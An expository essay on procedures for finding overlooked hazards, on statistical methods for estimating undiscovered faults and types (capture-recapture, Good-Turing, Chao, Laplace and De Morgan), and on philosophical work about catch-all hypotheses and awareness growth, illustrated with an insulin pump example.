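Chemical engineers have a more open-ended technique, the hazard and operability study. They take each part of a process and apply a set of guide words to it, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". A team applying "more" to the flow of insulin would ask what could push out too much, and a physicist on the team might suggest a change of pressure. Because the guide words aren't tied to particular hazards, the team can find one that isn't on anybody's list. But somebody still has to know enough to answer the questions.

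The best-known evidence on checklists comes from surgery. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, according to a 2009 study, but a 2014 study of 101 hospitals in Ontario found no significant fall. The surgical list mainly reminds staff to do things they already know to do, so neither study provides much evidence about finding new hazards. A checklist can also make people stop looking too early, much as the students in the fault-tree experiment trusted a diagram with half its branches missing. The team should therefore write its own list before opening the official one.

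### Training people to judge better

Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues tested forecasting training in a tournament that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011 to 2015. They randomly assigned some volunteers to a course of less than an hour that taught them, among other things, to look for reference classes, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Over the four years, forecasters who had taken the course had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those who had not.

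This is some of the strongest evidence for any procedure in this section, because the forecasts were about real events and the benefit lasted for months after a short course. But the tournament, like calibration tests, covered only questions that somebody had thought to ask.

Shorter exercises have also had some success. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) found that brief instruction in organising information made 43 analysts' probability estimates more consistent. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested about 40 minutes of training on 71 analysts who assess risks such as floods and terrorism for a European government, and on 118 students. The training included a group exercise based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.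 Afterwards, both groups were less inclined to look only for evidence that would confirm a hypothesis, although the analysts still gave the biased answer more than a third of the time. Everyone took the training, so practice with the test may explain part of the improvement. The researchers did not measure whether risk assessments became more accurate.

### Language models as critics

A team can also ask a language model what it has overlooked. The model may have learned from the 2011 report on pumps in aeroplanes, and could then raise a hazard that no one on the team could recall. It is best to ask before showing the model the team's own list, to ask for a specific mechanism for each hazard, and to check the answers against published sources. The main drawback is the work of sorting the answers, since a team that receives eighty suggestions may dismiss the important one along with the trivial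 ones.

In a large trial reported in *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?*, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) had an AI system point out vague or mistaken comments in randomly selected peer reviews at a machine-learning conference. About 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. So some people will act on a model's criticism, at least when revising is easy, but the trial did not test criticism of plans or whether a model can find a danger that a whole team has missed. Evidence about premortems doesn't settle this either. Product on Purpose's *Premortem* (2026), a guide to running the exercise with an AI agent, acknowledges that all the studies it relies on tested people working without one.

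### Choosing a procedure

The pump team could begin with the procedures that take little effort and draw on what its members already know, and have everyone write separately before anyone speaks. It should then search the records and bring in a red team of outsiders before the launch, because a fault that injures patients would be far worse than the expense.

| Procedure | What it can find | Cost | Strength of evidence |
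|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the alternative | Neglected evidence against a belief | Minutes | Moderate: improved calibration or accuracy in some experiments, but not all |
| Considering the unknowns | Gaps a person would recognise if prompted | Minutes | Moderate: two experiments, both with trivia questions |
| Premortem | Risks that someone on the team knows or can imagine | About an hour | Good for lowering confidence, limited for finding risks, weak for results |
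| Devil's advocate | Weak arguments and assumptions | One meeting | Mixed: real dissent worked better |
| Real dissenter | Doubts that somebody already has | Low, if people feel free to speak | Moderate: a few laboratory experiments |
| Red team | Faults that a determined outsider can exploit | Days to months | Individual cases |
| Adversarial collaboration | Errors on either side of a known dispute | Months | Individual cases |
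| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Evidence that conflicts with a listed explanation | Hours, plus training | Tested on analysts, with no gain in accuracy |
| Reference class | How often similar projects fail, and sometimes why | Hours to days | Depends on how similar the past cases are |
| Hazard checklist | Hazards that others have already met | Hours | Little direct evidence on new hazards |
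| Forecasting training | Errors in estimates, on questions somebody has asked | Under an hour | Strong: a randomised test over four years |
| Language model as critic | Hazards known to others but not to the team | Minutes, plus checking | Indirect: a large trial on peer reviews |

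## Estimating how much remains undiscovered

After the pump team finishes searching, it has to decide whether to search again, and its results contain some evidence about what it missed. If two engineers who worked separately found mostly the same faults, there are probably few left, and the less their lists overlap, the more there are likely to be. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, and Bunge and Fitzpatrick, in *Estimating the Number of Species*, mention less obvious uses, such as estimating how many dies a mint used for an ancient coin.

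### Two independent searches

Suppose reviewer A reads the pump's software and finds 20 faults. Reviewer B reads it without talking to A and finds 15, of which 10 are also on A's list. So B found half of A's 20 faults. If B was just as good at finding the faults that A missed, B found half of all the faults there are. Since B found 15, there should be 30 in total:

estimated total = A's faults × B's faults / shared faults = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

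Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, so about 5 remain. Biologists call the method capture–recapture because they catch some animals, mark and release them, and then count how many in a second catch have marks. According to Significance's *Words, words, words*, people were already using it to estimate fish populations in the 19th century.

With numbers this small, chance alone gives the estimate a standard error of about four faults, so there could easily be none left, or ten. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated code inspections with faults of varying difficulty and inspectors of varying skill. Chapman's version of the method was the best of six. It adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end, which for the pump gives 21 × 16 / 11 − 1, or 29.5 faults. Chapman's version led to better decisions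 about whether to inspect again than the usual practice of never doing so. That practice is risky, because a review they cite found that inspections catch only 57% of defects on average.

### Shared blind spots

The method assumes that the software stays the same between reviews, that the reviewers work independently, and that every fault is equally easy to find. The last assumption is rarely true. Suppose the software has 20 easy faults, of which each reviewer finds 80%, and 20 hard ones, of which each finds 10%. Each reviewer will find about 18 faults, and they will have about 13 in common. The estimated total is then 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. Since the reviewers have found about 23 faults between them, they will think that about 2 remain, when there are actually about 17 left.

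The reviewers in this example worked independently, and the estimate was still far too low. Similar training would make the error worse. If neither reviewer knows how air pressure affects insulin, both will miss every fault connected with it, and the estimate will be the same whether there are no such faults or a hundred. Two red teams with the same background would have this problem too. The estimate will be too high if A concentrates on dosing and B on alarms, because they will find few of the same faults.

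The *Significance* article treats each of Shakespeare's plays as a list of words and estimates his vocabulary from the overlap between plays. *Macbeth* and *Hamlet* give an estimate of 10,618 words, although he used about 30,000 in his works. The estimate is too low because words such as "and" and "the" appear in every play, which inflates the overlap. Adding *Romeo and Juliet* raises the estimate to 79,231, and adding *The Merchant of Venice* lowers it to 58,044. With more lists, statisticians can correct for some of the differences between words, but the estimate then depends heavily on the model they choose.

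Tests on software show the same weakness. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared estimates with the actual number of defects in requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend a version called the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Its simplest form takes the number of defects found and adds a fraction of those that only one inspector found. If five inspectors find 40 defects, 15 of which were found by only one inspector, the estimated total is 40 + 15 × 4/5, or 52. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues) reports that most evaluations favour the jackknife, but that there is too little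 experience of using it in practice.

An obvious remedy is to adjust each estimate by the error in earlier ones. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that a correction based on experience helped. Briand and colleagues also tried adjusting for past errors but were less impressed, because they had theoretical objections that their data supported. They also cite a study in which inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found, and the median error was zero. That is surprisingly good, but individual guesses may have been far off, since a median error of zero only means that high and low guesses balanced out.

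### The chance that the next incident is of a new type

Often there is no second searcher, only a record that grows over time. Suppose patients have reported 200 incidents with the pump, and the team has sorted them into types. Twelve of the types have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is:

types seen once / number of incidents = 12 / 200 = 6%

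The reason is that any of the 200 reports can be treated as if it had arrived last. It would then have been a new type if none of the other 199 reports were like it, which is true of 12 of the 200. If the next incident comes from the same source as the others, its chance of being a new type should also be about 12 in 200.

The mathematician Alan Turing realised while codebreaking in the Second World War that it is informative to count how many types have occurred once, twice and so on (Zabell, 1992, *Predicting the Unpredictable*). Turing's statistical assistant, I. J. Good, published the method in 1953.

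Twelve is a small count, so the true chance could easily be 4% or 8%. The estimate also depends on how the team sorts the reports. If it treats bubbles on a plane and bubbles on a mountain road as different types, more types will have occurred only once and the estimate will rise. The 6% is the chance that an incident will be of a new type, and it doesn't measure how many types remain unseen. The team should expect about three of the next 50 incidents to be of new types, but those could come from a group of 20 unseen types or 2,000.

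### A minimum number of unseen types

In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao proposed a way to estimate the smallest plausible number of unseen types. It also uses the number of types seen twice. If there are four of those, the minimum is:

(types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice) = 12² / (2 × 4) = 18

Suppose all types are equally common, and each occurs λ times on average in 200 reports. If incidents happen independently, the numbers of types that occur never, once and twice will be in the proportions 1 : λ : λ²/2. So the ratio of never to once is 1/λ, which is half the ratio of once to twice. In the pump's records, 12 types occur once and 4 occur twice, a ratio of 3. The ratio of never to once should therefore be 1.5, which gives an estimate of 1.5 × 12 = 18 types that never occur in the records.

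In reality some types are much rarer than others, and the rare ones are the most likely to be missing from the records, so 18 is a minimum for the number of unseen types. This figure agrees with the Good–Turing estimate, because 18 types that each caused one incident in 300 would together cause 6% of incidents.

The result is sensitive to small changes. If three types rather than four had been seen twice, the minimum would be 24, and if five had, it would be about 14. Chance could therefore push the calculated minimum above the true number. The reports can't establish a maximum, because thousands of types could be too rare to appear in any of the 200.

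### How far ahead forecasts can reach

The team may care less about how many types exist than about how many it will encounter in the next year. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) describes this as the difference between how much one could discover and how much one will. The second is often easier to estimate.

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, tell the story and give the answer from a formula that Good and George Toulmin published in 1956:

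118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75

To see where the alternating signs come from, take a species of which Corbet would catch λ specimens on an average trip. The chance that he misses it on the first trip is e^−λ. The chance that he catches it on the second is 1 − e^−λ, which can be written as λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − … Multiplying the two gives:

e^−λ λ − e^−λ λ²/2 + e^−λ λ³/6 − …

These terms are the chances of catching the species exactly once, twice and three times on a single trip. Adding up each term over all species gives the expected number of species caught that many times, and Corbet's table contains the actual numbers.

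For a second trip t times as long as the first, the formula multiplies its successive terms by t, t², t³ and so on. This works well when t is 1 or less. When t is 10, the formula multiplies the number of species caught nine times by a billion, so even small chance variations in the counts make the forecast useless.

Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, applied these ideas to Shakespeare, whose known works contain 884,647 words. He used 31,534 different words, 14,376 of them only once. If somebody discovered the same amount of new Shakespeare, it should contain about 11,460 words that he had not used before. They also worked out the lowest and highest numbers of new words that would fit the counts reasonably well:

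| Amount of new text | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| As much as survives | 11,205 | 11,732 |
| 3 times as much | 23,828 | 29,411 |
| 10 times as much | 34,640 | 86,600 |
| 20 times as much | 35,530 | 167,454 |
| Unlimited | 35,554 | No limit |

Efron and Thisted conclude that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words that he never used. Chao's simpler formula gives a minimum of about 23,800. If additional text were more than ten times as long as the surviving text, the lowest estimate of new words in it would hardly rise with length while the highest would keep growing, so the word counts contain little information about samples that large.

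A formula that fits the known counts well can't by itself settle how much remains undiscovered. A formula of Fisher's fitted Shakespeare's word counts almost perfectly but implied that Shakespeare knew infinitely many words. Efron and Thisted found other solutions that also fitted the data and gave lower forecasts.

Orlitsky and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about how common the unseen species are, such forecasts can be reliable for a new sample up to roughly log n times as large as the original, where n is the number of observations so far. Their method cuts the Good–Toulmin series off at many different points and averages the results, so that errors in opposite directions cancel out. No method can forecast much further for every possible source. Because the range grows with the logarithm of n, a team that wants to double it has to square its number of observations, for example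 from 200 incidents to 40,000.

This limit applies to the worst case, and real data can be easier to extrapolate from. In one test, Orlitsky and colleagues used a fifth of the 31,999 words in *Hamlet* to estimate fairly accurately how many different words the whole play contains.

To forecast further, statisticians have to assume something about the rarest species. A common assumption is a power law, under which new species keep turning up at a steadily falling rate. Eriksson then estimates the number of new species in a sample r times as large as the first as:

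S × ((1 + r)^α − 1)

S is the number of species seen so far, and α is the share of them seen only once. For ten times as much Shakespeare, the formula gives about 62,600 new words, which is within Efron and Thisted's range. But its estimate grows without limit as the amount of text increases, so it must eventually be too high for any real author.

### Events that have never happened

Sometimes the team can name an event that has never occurred. Suppose patients have worn the pump on 200 flights without an overdose. Dividing 0 by 200 would give a chance of zero, which is clearly too confident. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the rule of succession. If an event has happened n times in N trials, the chance that it will happen next time is:

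(n + 1) / (N + 2)

For the pump, that is 1/202, or about 0.5%. Laplace assumed that before the first trial, every possible chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. A marker ball dropped at random on a line can represent the unknown chance of an overdose by its distance from the left end. One more ball is then dropped at random for each flight, and any ball that lands to the left of the marker counts as an overdose. After 200 flights, the 201 balls have 202 gaps between and beside them, and the next ball is equally likely to land in any gap. Only one gap is to the left of the marker, because no ball has landed on that side.

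Laplace's assumption is strong. It puts the chance of an overdose on the first flight at 1/2, which is absurd for a carefully designed pump. The answer also depends on how the team divides up the possibilities. Laplace's general rule for t possible outcomes is (n + 1) / (N + t). If the team lists nine kinds of mishap as well as a safe flight, each mishap has a 1/210 chance after 200 safe flights, and together they have a 4.3% chance. Listing the mishaps separately makes trouble seem almost nine times as likely, though nobody has learned anything new about the pump. Unpacking has a similar effect on people's intuitive judgments.

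### Species nobody has named

Laplace's rule only covers outcomes that somebody has listed. In 1838 the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan added one more category, for kinds "not yet come out". If the list contains t kinds, the chance that the next observation is something new is:

1 / (N + t + 1)

Zabell explains the rule with an urn that contains one black ball and a ball of a different colour for each known kind. Whenever someone draws a coloured ball, she puts it back with another of the same colour. When she draws the black ball, she puts it back with a ball of a new colour. The black ball allows for a new kind without anyone having to say what it will be.

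This could seem arbitrary, and De Morgan didn't justify it. Zabell does so using the work of the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman. An explorer who has never heard of pandas can't say how likely she is to see one. But she can have opinions about patterns, such as seeing one kind of animal on Monday, the same kind on Tuesday and a different kind on Wednesday. Suppose she thinks that only the number of sightings of each kind matters, not their order or the names of the animals. Kingman proved that her beliefs then amount to opinions about how common the commonest kind is, how common the next commonest is, and so on. If she adopts a standard set of opinions meant to represent ignorance, the chance of something new is:

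θ / (N + θ)

The number θ is the weight of the black ball. De Morgan's rule is the case where θ is 1 and she starts with no known kinds.

For the pump's 200 incidents, that version of De Morgan's rule gives 1/201, or 0.5%, compared with 6% from Good–Turing. The two differ so much because De Morgan's rule, though meant to represent ignorance, assumes a fixed pattern for how quickly new types become rarer and ignores how often they have been turning up. A team that has just seen a dozen types for the first time has good reason to expect more, so the 6% seems much more sensible here.

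Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, examines a more flexible rule, in which past novelty raises the chance of more:

chance of something new = (α × kinds seen so far + θ) / (N + θ)

If the team has seen 40 types in its 200 incidents and sets α at 0.25 and θ at 2, the chance is 12/202, or about 6%. When α is 0 and θ is 1, the rule becomes De Morgan's. Somebody still has to choose α and θ, with little to guide them. Smithson (2019), in *Incompletely Known Sample Spaces*, found very few guidelines for forming beliefs about an incomplete list of possibilities, and very little research on how people do it.

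### When the estimates fail

All these methods need repeated observations from a stable source. Efron and Thisted warn that their forecast would not hold if the newly discovered works of Shakespeare were all business letters. If the company updates the pump's software or starts selling it for use in children, the old reports will be a poor guide to the new incidents. The methods are even less useful for an event that can happen only once, since there are no past cases to count.

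Discoveries can also come in clusters. Eriksson imagines that all the animals in a region live in one cave, so that an explorer finds either all of them or none. Until she finds the cave, her records contain no hint of how many there are. Pump faults could cluster in the same way if one untested condition, such as low air pressure, triggered a dozen of them.

The estimates also count every type equally, regardless of how much harm it does. The new type of incident that has a 6% chance of occurring could be a sticky button or a fatal overdose. The team could separately count the types that injured someone, but there would probably be too few cases for a useful estimate. Because deaths are rare in most safety records, the methods are least reliable for fatal dangers.

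Finally, the estimates cover only what the search could have detected. If patients who faint on planes blame the journey and never report it, the overdoses will not appear in the pump's records, however many reports the company collects. A new search method can reveal faults that earlier records gave no reason to expect. *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the emergency fixes that developers of the programming language PHP issued in October 2026, after researchers auditing it with AI models found critical flaws. Human experts had audited PHP in 2024, but they examined only the most critical components, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). Their findings therefore could not have supported an estimate for the rest of the code.

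## Giving probability to possibilities you have not thought of

The methods for estimating what remains undiscovered need long records, but the thirsty man has only one illness to explain. He gives a probability of 0.6 to the hot weather, 0.3 to salty food and 0.1 to his new pill. These add up to 1, which leaves no probability for an explanation he hasn't thought of.

This becomes a problem when a doctor mentions diabetes. The standard rule for learning from evidence, called conditionalisation, is:

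new credence in an explanation = old credence × chance of the evidence if the explanation is true / overall chance of the evidence

If diabetes starts with a probability of 0, it stays at 0, because 0 multiplied by anything is 0. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, points out that the same would have happened to Einstein's general relativity. A physicist who had already divided all her probability among older theories would have had to give the new one 0, and no observation could then have raised it.

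### The catch-all

The man could avoid this by holding some probability back. In 1970 the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony described a "catch-all" hypothesis, that none of the listed possibilities is right. If the man gives the catch-all 0.2 and divides the rest in the same proportions as before, he has 0.48 for the weather, 0.24 for salty food and 0.08 for the pill. When the doctor mentions diabetes, he can take its probability from the 0.2.

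Critics object that he has no basis for choosing 0.2 rather than 0.02 or 0.7. He can compare the weather with salty food by asking what each would do to him, but he can't ask that about a cause he hasn't thought of. For this reason, the philosopher Wesley Salmon thought no one could reliably evaluate the catch-all's probability.

He would also struggle to update the probability of the catch-all. Suppose the weather turns cool and he is still thirsty. He might put the chance of still being thirsty at 0.1 if the heat was to blame, and at 0.5 if the food or the pill was. But he also needs a number for the case where the cause is something he hasn't thought of. If he says 0.9, the probability of the catch-all rises from 0.2 to 0.46. If he says 0.2, it falls to 0.16. The same evidence can therefore count for or against the catch-all, depending on a number he seems to have no way of knowing.

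In 1992, the philosopher John Earman added the objection that if every new theory takes its share from the catch-all, later theories start with less and less. If each one takes half of what remains of 0.2, the first gets 0.1 and the tenth gets 0.0002, so the tenth has little chance of ever being believed. He also thought that taking a share from the catch-all is a poor description of what happens when a theory is revolutionary, because such a theory makes scientists reconsider all their old ones.

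His first complaint can be answered fairly well, because the catch-all's probability can rise as well as fall. Someone who keeps discovering explanations she had missed has evidence that there are more, just as a run of new incident types suggests that others will follow. His second complaint is more serious and is discussed below.

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, answers the other critics by arguing that people can know a good deal about a possibility without knowing what it is. In her example, a woman who has never heard of short stories gets a wrapped book from a friend and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. If the friend loves experimental literature, the woman has good reason to think that it is neither, and she may be surer of that than of whether a novel is more likely than poems. So a catch-all such as "neither" can be easier to judge than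 the possibilities on the list.

Similarly, the thirsty man knows that there are many illnesses he has never heard of and that few of them would clear up because the weather had changed, so 0.9 is a more sensible answer than 0.2. But de Canson's examples show only that people sometimes have a basis for judging how probable the catch-all is. When they have almost no basis, a range such as 0.1 to 0.4 may represent their opinion better than a single number. De Canson thinks this approach is worth exploring.

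Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that the catch-all makes sense to the person who is supposed to have a credence in it. To understand "everything else", she would apparently need to grasp the full set of possibilities, including those she can't describe. They admit that this objection might rule out too much, since people have credences in many things they can't describe exactly. They still prefer a model in which a person's credences cover only the possibilities she is aware of.

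De Canson's *On Algebra Relativisation* uses a bet to argue against Steele and Stefánsson's model. Suppose a woman can name only two kinds of film, comedies and thrillers. Under the model, she must be certain that tonight's film is one or the other, so she should be willing to bet her life on it. That is absurd, because being unable to name a third kind is different from thinking that there isn't one. If she did think that, she would be convinced of something false, and the bet would look safe to her.

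The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn suggest keeping the catch-all but giving it no definite number. The man would then say, "If it is one of these three, there is a 60% chance that it is the weather." Romanovskiy defends this proposal, though he doesn't think that people must always include a catch-all. The proposal works well for comparing the explanations on the list. But to decide whether to see a doctor, the man needs at least a rough figure for the chance that all three are wrong.

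### Unconceived alternatives

The best-known argument for a large catch-all comes from the history of science. Stanford (2006), in *Exceeding our grasp*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than every rival they have considered.
2. This is reliable only if they have considered all the serious rivals.
3. In the past they repeatedly had not. Later scientists accepted theories that the earlier evidence had supported about equally well, but that nobody had thought of at the time.
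4. Today's scientists are probably in the same position, so their fundamental theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of.

Stanford's main case is heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and build the same part in the child. According to Stanford, it never occurred to Darwin that parent and child might resemble each other because both had grown from the same inherited material.

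Philosophers disagree about how new the argument is. Stanford regards it as more powerful than the older argument that many successful theories have turned out to be false, but Devitt (2009), in *Are Unconceived Alternatives a Problem for Scientific Realism?*, treats it as a version of that argument. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, report a similar criticism by Juha Saatsi. The disagreement hardly matters to someone deciding how much probability to give a catch-all, since either argument is a reason to give it more.

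The replies about how widely scientists search matter more. In 2008 Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that even if individuals such as Darwin missed an alternative, the scientific community as a whole might not have. There are far more scientists now than in Darwin's day, and they have better instruments, so they may leave fewer alternatives undiscovered. Stanford answered in 2015 that peer review and competition for grants have made scientists more cautious about unorthodox ideas. He also attributes the problem to the limits of human minds. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* quotes him calling them "not well-suited to exhausting" the serious alternatives. If he is right, a large group of scientists may be as likely as a small one to all miss the same alternative. Today's scientists probably do search more widely, but nobody has measured how much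 that helps.

*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* raises a different objection, that the historical record is not evidence that any particular field is missing alternatives. Darwin's failure to think of a rival theory of heredity, for example, is little evidence that plate tectonics has rivals no one has thought of. But the same paper puts the burden on defenders of current theories to show that missing alternatives are unlikely, which seems fair. A field's own record would be better evidence than the record of science in general.

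A theory can also be wrong in some respects and right in others. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, defends realism, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true, against Stanford. Realists often reply that later theories keep the parts that made earlier ones successful. Physicists, for example, gave up the idea that light is a vibration in an invisible substance called the ether but kept Augustin-Jean Fresnel's equations for how much light glass reflects. A physicist in 1850 should have given the catch-all a high probability for "What is light?" and a low one for "How much light will this window reflect?" Stanford's argument is about fundamental theories, so it gives no reason to doubt answers to everyday questions, such as a mechanic's finding that a battery is flat.

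### Making room for something new

Philosophers call it awareness growth when a person considers a possibility for the first time. Suppose a driver whose car won't start gives a credence of 0.6 to the battery being the cause and 0.4 to the starter. A friend suggests the fuel pump, and she decides to give it 0.2. She then has to lower her credences in the battery and the starter by a total of 0.2.

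In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which the philosopher Richard Bradley also defended in 2017. The old possibilities keep their ratios:

old credence in A / old credence in B = new credence in A / new credence in B

The driver multiplies both old credences by 0.8, which gives 0.48 for the battery and 0.32 for the starter. The battery is still one and a half times as likely as the starter. The rule gets its name because it reverses conditionalisation. If she later rules out the fuel pump, conditionalisation scales the other two credences back up to 0.6 and 0.4.

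The rule doesn't determine how much probability the fuel pump should get, which *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism* (2020) describes as a key limitation. She could give it 0.01 or 0.9 and still keep the old ratio.

If she had started with a catch-all, she could have taken the fuel pump's share from that:

| | No catch-all: before | After | With a catch-all: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
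| Battery | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Starter | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Fuel pump | – | 0.20 | – | 0.15 |
| Something else | – | – | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The ratio of her credence in the battery to her credence in the starter stays the same throughout. But with a catch-all, she doesn't have to become less confident about the battery because her friend spoke, and she still has 0.05 for whatever neither of them has thought of. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) gives a similar example with coloured balls in an urn, where the credence for a newly discovered colour is taken from the credence for "a new colour" and the credences for red and blue don't change.

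Keeping the ratios makes sense when the new possibility has no bearing on how the old ones compare. Schipper shows that the rule he examined for new types of incident has this feature. The chance that the next incident will be of a known type is:

(times that type has occurred − α) / (N + θ)

When a new type turns up, N rises equally for all the known types and their numerators stay the same, so the ratios between their probabilities don't change. This is reasonable for the insulin pump, because the first report of a sticky button is no reason to think that leaks have become more common relative to battery failures.

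### Adding a possibility and splitting one

The fuel pump is an addition to the driver's list because it is an alternative to the battery and the starter. She might instead split an existing possibility by realising that "the battery" covers two cases, a flat battery and a loose cable. Under Bradley's rule for splitting, the battery keeps its probability of 0.6, and she divides that between the two cases.

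Pettigrew thinks even this can be wrong. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, someone who knows nothing about her friend Jan's politics gives a credence of 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. She then learns that liberals divide into classical liberals and ordoliberals, who want the state to keep markets competitive. She still knows nothing about which of the four possibilities is most common, so she gives each 1/4, which raises her credence that Jan is liberal from 1/3 to 1/2. Pettigrew considers this reasonable because she would have started with these credences if she had known of all four possibilities.

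This reasoning is hard to accept. If she then learned that there are five kinds of conservative, it would put her credence that Jan is conservative at 5/8, although she would know nothing more about Jan. Laplace's rule has the same weakness when someone lists a pump's mishaps separately. Dividing liberals into kinds should raise her credence that Jan is liberal only if she has some reason to think that groups with more subgroups have more members.

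### When the new possibility changes the old comparison

Steele and Stefánsson give stronger counterexamples. In one, a man sees his wife go into his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. He thinks an affair is four times as likely as an ordinary friendship. Then someone suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. The party would explain the lie without an affair, so he now thinks friendship is more likely than an affair. He seems quite reasonable, even though the ratio between the two probabilities has changed.

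They also describe physicists before Einstein who were comparing the hypothesis that everyone measures the same speed for light with the hypothesis that the measured speed depends on how fast the observer is moving. When Einstein proposed special relativity, the first hypothesis became more believable relative to the second. Earman had this kind of change in mind when he complained about the catch-all.

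Splitting can have the same effect. A woman is wondering whether tonight's foreign film will be a thriller or a comedy when she realizes that its language could be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose a film with easy language, which she associates with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely to her than before.

Defenders of the rule could reply that she should have worked this out earlier, because she already knew what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she lacked a necessary step in the argument until she thought about language. Defenders could also say that each case involves two changes: the man first adds the party and keeps his old ratio, and then learns something that alters it. Steele and Stefánsson find the second change mysterious, since he receives no new evidence after hearing the suggestion.

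The man counted his wife's lie as strong evidence of an affair because he couldn't think of an innocent reason for it. Now that he can, the lie is weaker evidence than he thought, and he has to weigh it again. He should reach the same conclusion whether we describe this as one change or two.

Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule holds when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, uses two examples to show that it is difficult to say when a possibility is irrelevant.

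In the first, a guest in a flat hears someone singing in the shower. He gives 0.5 to the landlord and 0.5 to his friend Bob, who is the only tenant he knows of. Then it occurs to him that there could be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair coin. She gives 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to a picture of a lion, because she thinks that the tails side always has a lion on it. Then she learns that some coins have Stonehenge there instead. If the new possibility gets 0.2 in each case, the sensible results are:

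| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shower | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

The landlord and Bob should remain equally probable, but heads and the lion should not. Yet "a tenant" had the same credence as "Bob", just as "tails" had the same credence as "lion". In both cases, somebody then discovers a second way for the broader description to be true, so no rule based only on the old credences can get both cases right.

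Mahtani thinks that people have attitudes even towards possibilities that have not occurred to them. For example, a first-time guest in a large shared house would be only mildly surprised to hear of another tenant, while an old friend who had often stayed in a household's small flat would be astonished. She thinks these attitudes help determine how people's credences should change. That may be right, but a person can discover such an attitude only by imagining how surprised she would be, and by then she has already thought of the possibility.

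Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that people must first revise their view of what is possible, and only then extend their credences to the new possibilities. This fits Mahtani's examples well. Once the woman sees that Stonehenge is another way for the coin to land tails, she keeps tails at 0.5 because the coin is fair, and only has to divide that 0.5 between the two pictures.

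### Whether there is a general rule

Most of the recent work loosens reverse Bayesianism or limits where it applies. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the original theory so that a discovery can rule out an old possibility. Pettigrew applied six arguments for conditionalisation to awareness growth. All six support the same response to new evidence, but they support three different norms for awareness growth. One allows any new credences, one restricts them modestly, and one is implausibly strict. He concludes that people have much more freedom in responding to a new possibility than to new evidence.

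Schipper's 2025 paper shows that a small doubt can break the rule. Suppose a woman is 90% confident in one set of credences and 10% confident in another, and always acts on the set she trusts most. When she becomes aware of something new, she can extend the first set in many ways that keep its ratios. If she spreads her 90% evenly over ten of these extensions, each gets 9%. If the second set has only one extension, that extension keeps the full 10%, so she switches to it and her ratios change. The result depends on her acting on a single set. If she averaged the sets, weighted by her trust in each, her old ratios would stay the same. But Schipper is right to worry that someone whose list has just proved incomplete has less reason to trust the ratios she based on it.

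It also matters who suggests the new possibility. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes that when people have different interests, one of them may bring up a possibility for strategic reasons. For example, a mechanic who mentions a rare gearbox fault may want to sell a gearbox, so the driver should ask why he mentioned it before she assigns the fault any probability.

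Few studies have tested how people revise their beliefs when something unforeseen happens. Two experiments published in 2022 by the economist Christoph Becker and his colleagues found no systematic departure from reverse Bayesianism. People seem to keep the old ratios between their probabilities, at least in simple experiments, so the greater danger may be that they keep them when they should not.

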